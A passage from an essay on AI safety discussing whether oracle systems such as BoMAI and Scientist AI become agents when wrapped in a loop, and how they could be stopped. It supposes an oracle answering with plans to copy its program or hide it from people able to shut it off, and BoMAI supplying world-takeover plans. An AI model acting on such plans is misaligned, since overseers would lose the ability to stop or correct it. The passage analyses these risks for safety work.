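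The combined system is an agent by the test in Kenton and colleagues' *Discovering Agents*, even if the oracle isn't, because the system would act differently if its actions had different effects. But it may be easier to stop than an agent that has learned to protect itself. The program keeps going only because somebody wrote a loop and left it running, and the oracle has no motive of its own to restart it. This advantage disappears if the user asks for the plan most likely to succeed despite interference, because an accurate answer might include copying the program or hiding it from the people who could switch it off.

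BoMAI has the same weakness. It gains nothing from what the operator does after leaving the sealed room, so it has no reason to print a plan for taking over the world. But if the operator asks for an ambitious plan and rewards the most impressive one, BoMAI will try to supply it, and the room doesn't limit the plan's effects after the operator leaves with it.

Developers can reduce this danger by restricting what people ask and what programs may do with the answers. If people ask the oracle only to forecast the results of a few plans they already understand, they still do most of the searching themselves. Scientist AI's surrounding code would also estimate the harm from releasing each answer. Both precautions make the system slower or less useful, much as MONA loses good plans that its overseer cannot recognise. A company competing on speed would have a reason to let the oracle do more of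 the searching and let a program act on the results without waiting for a person.
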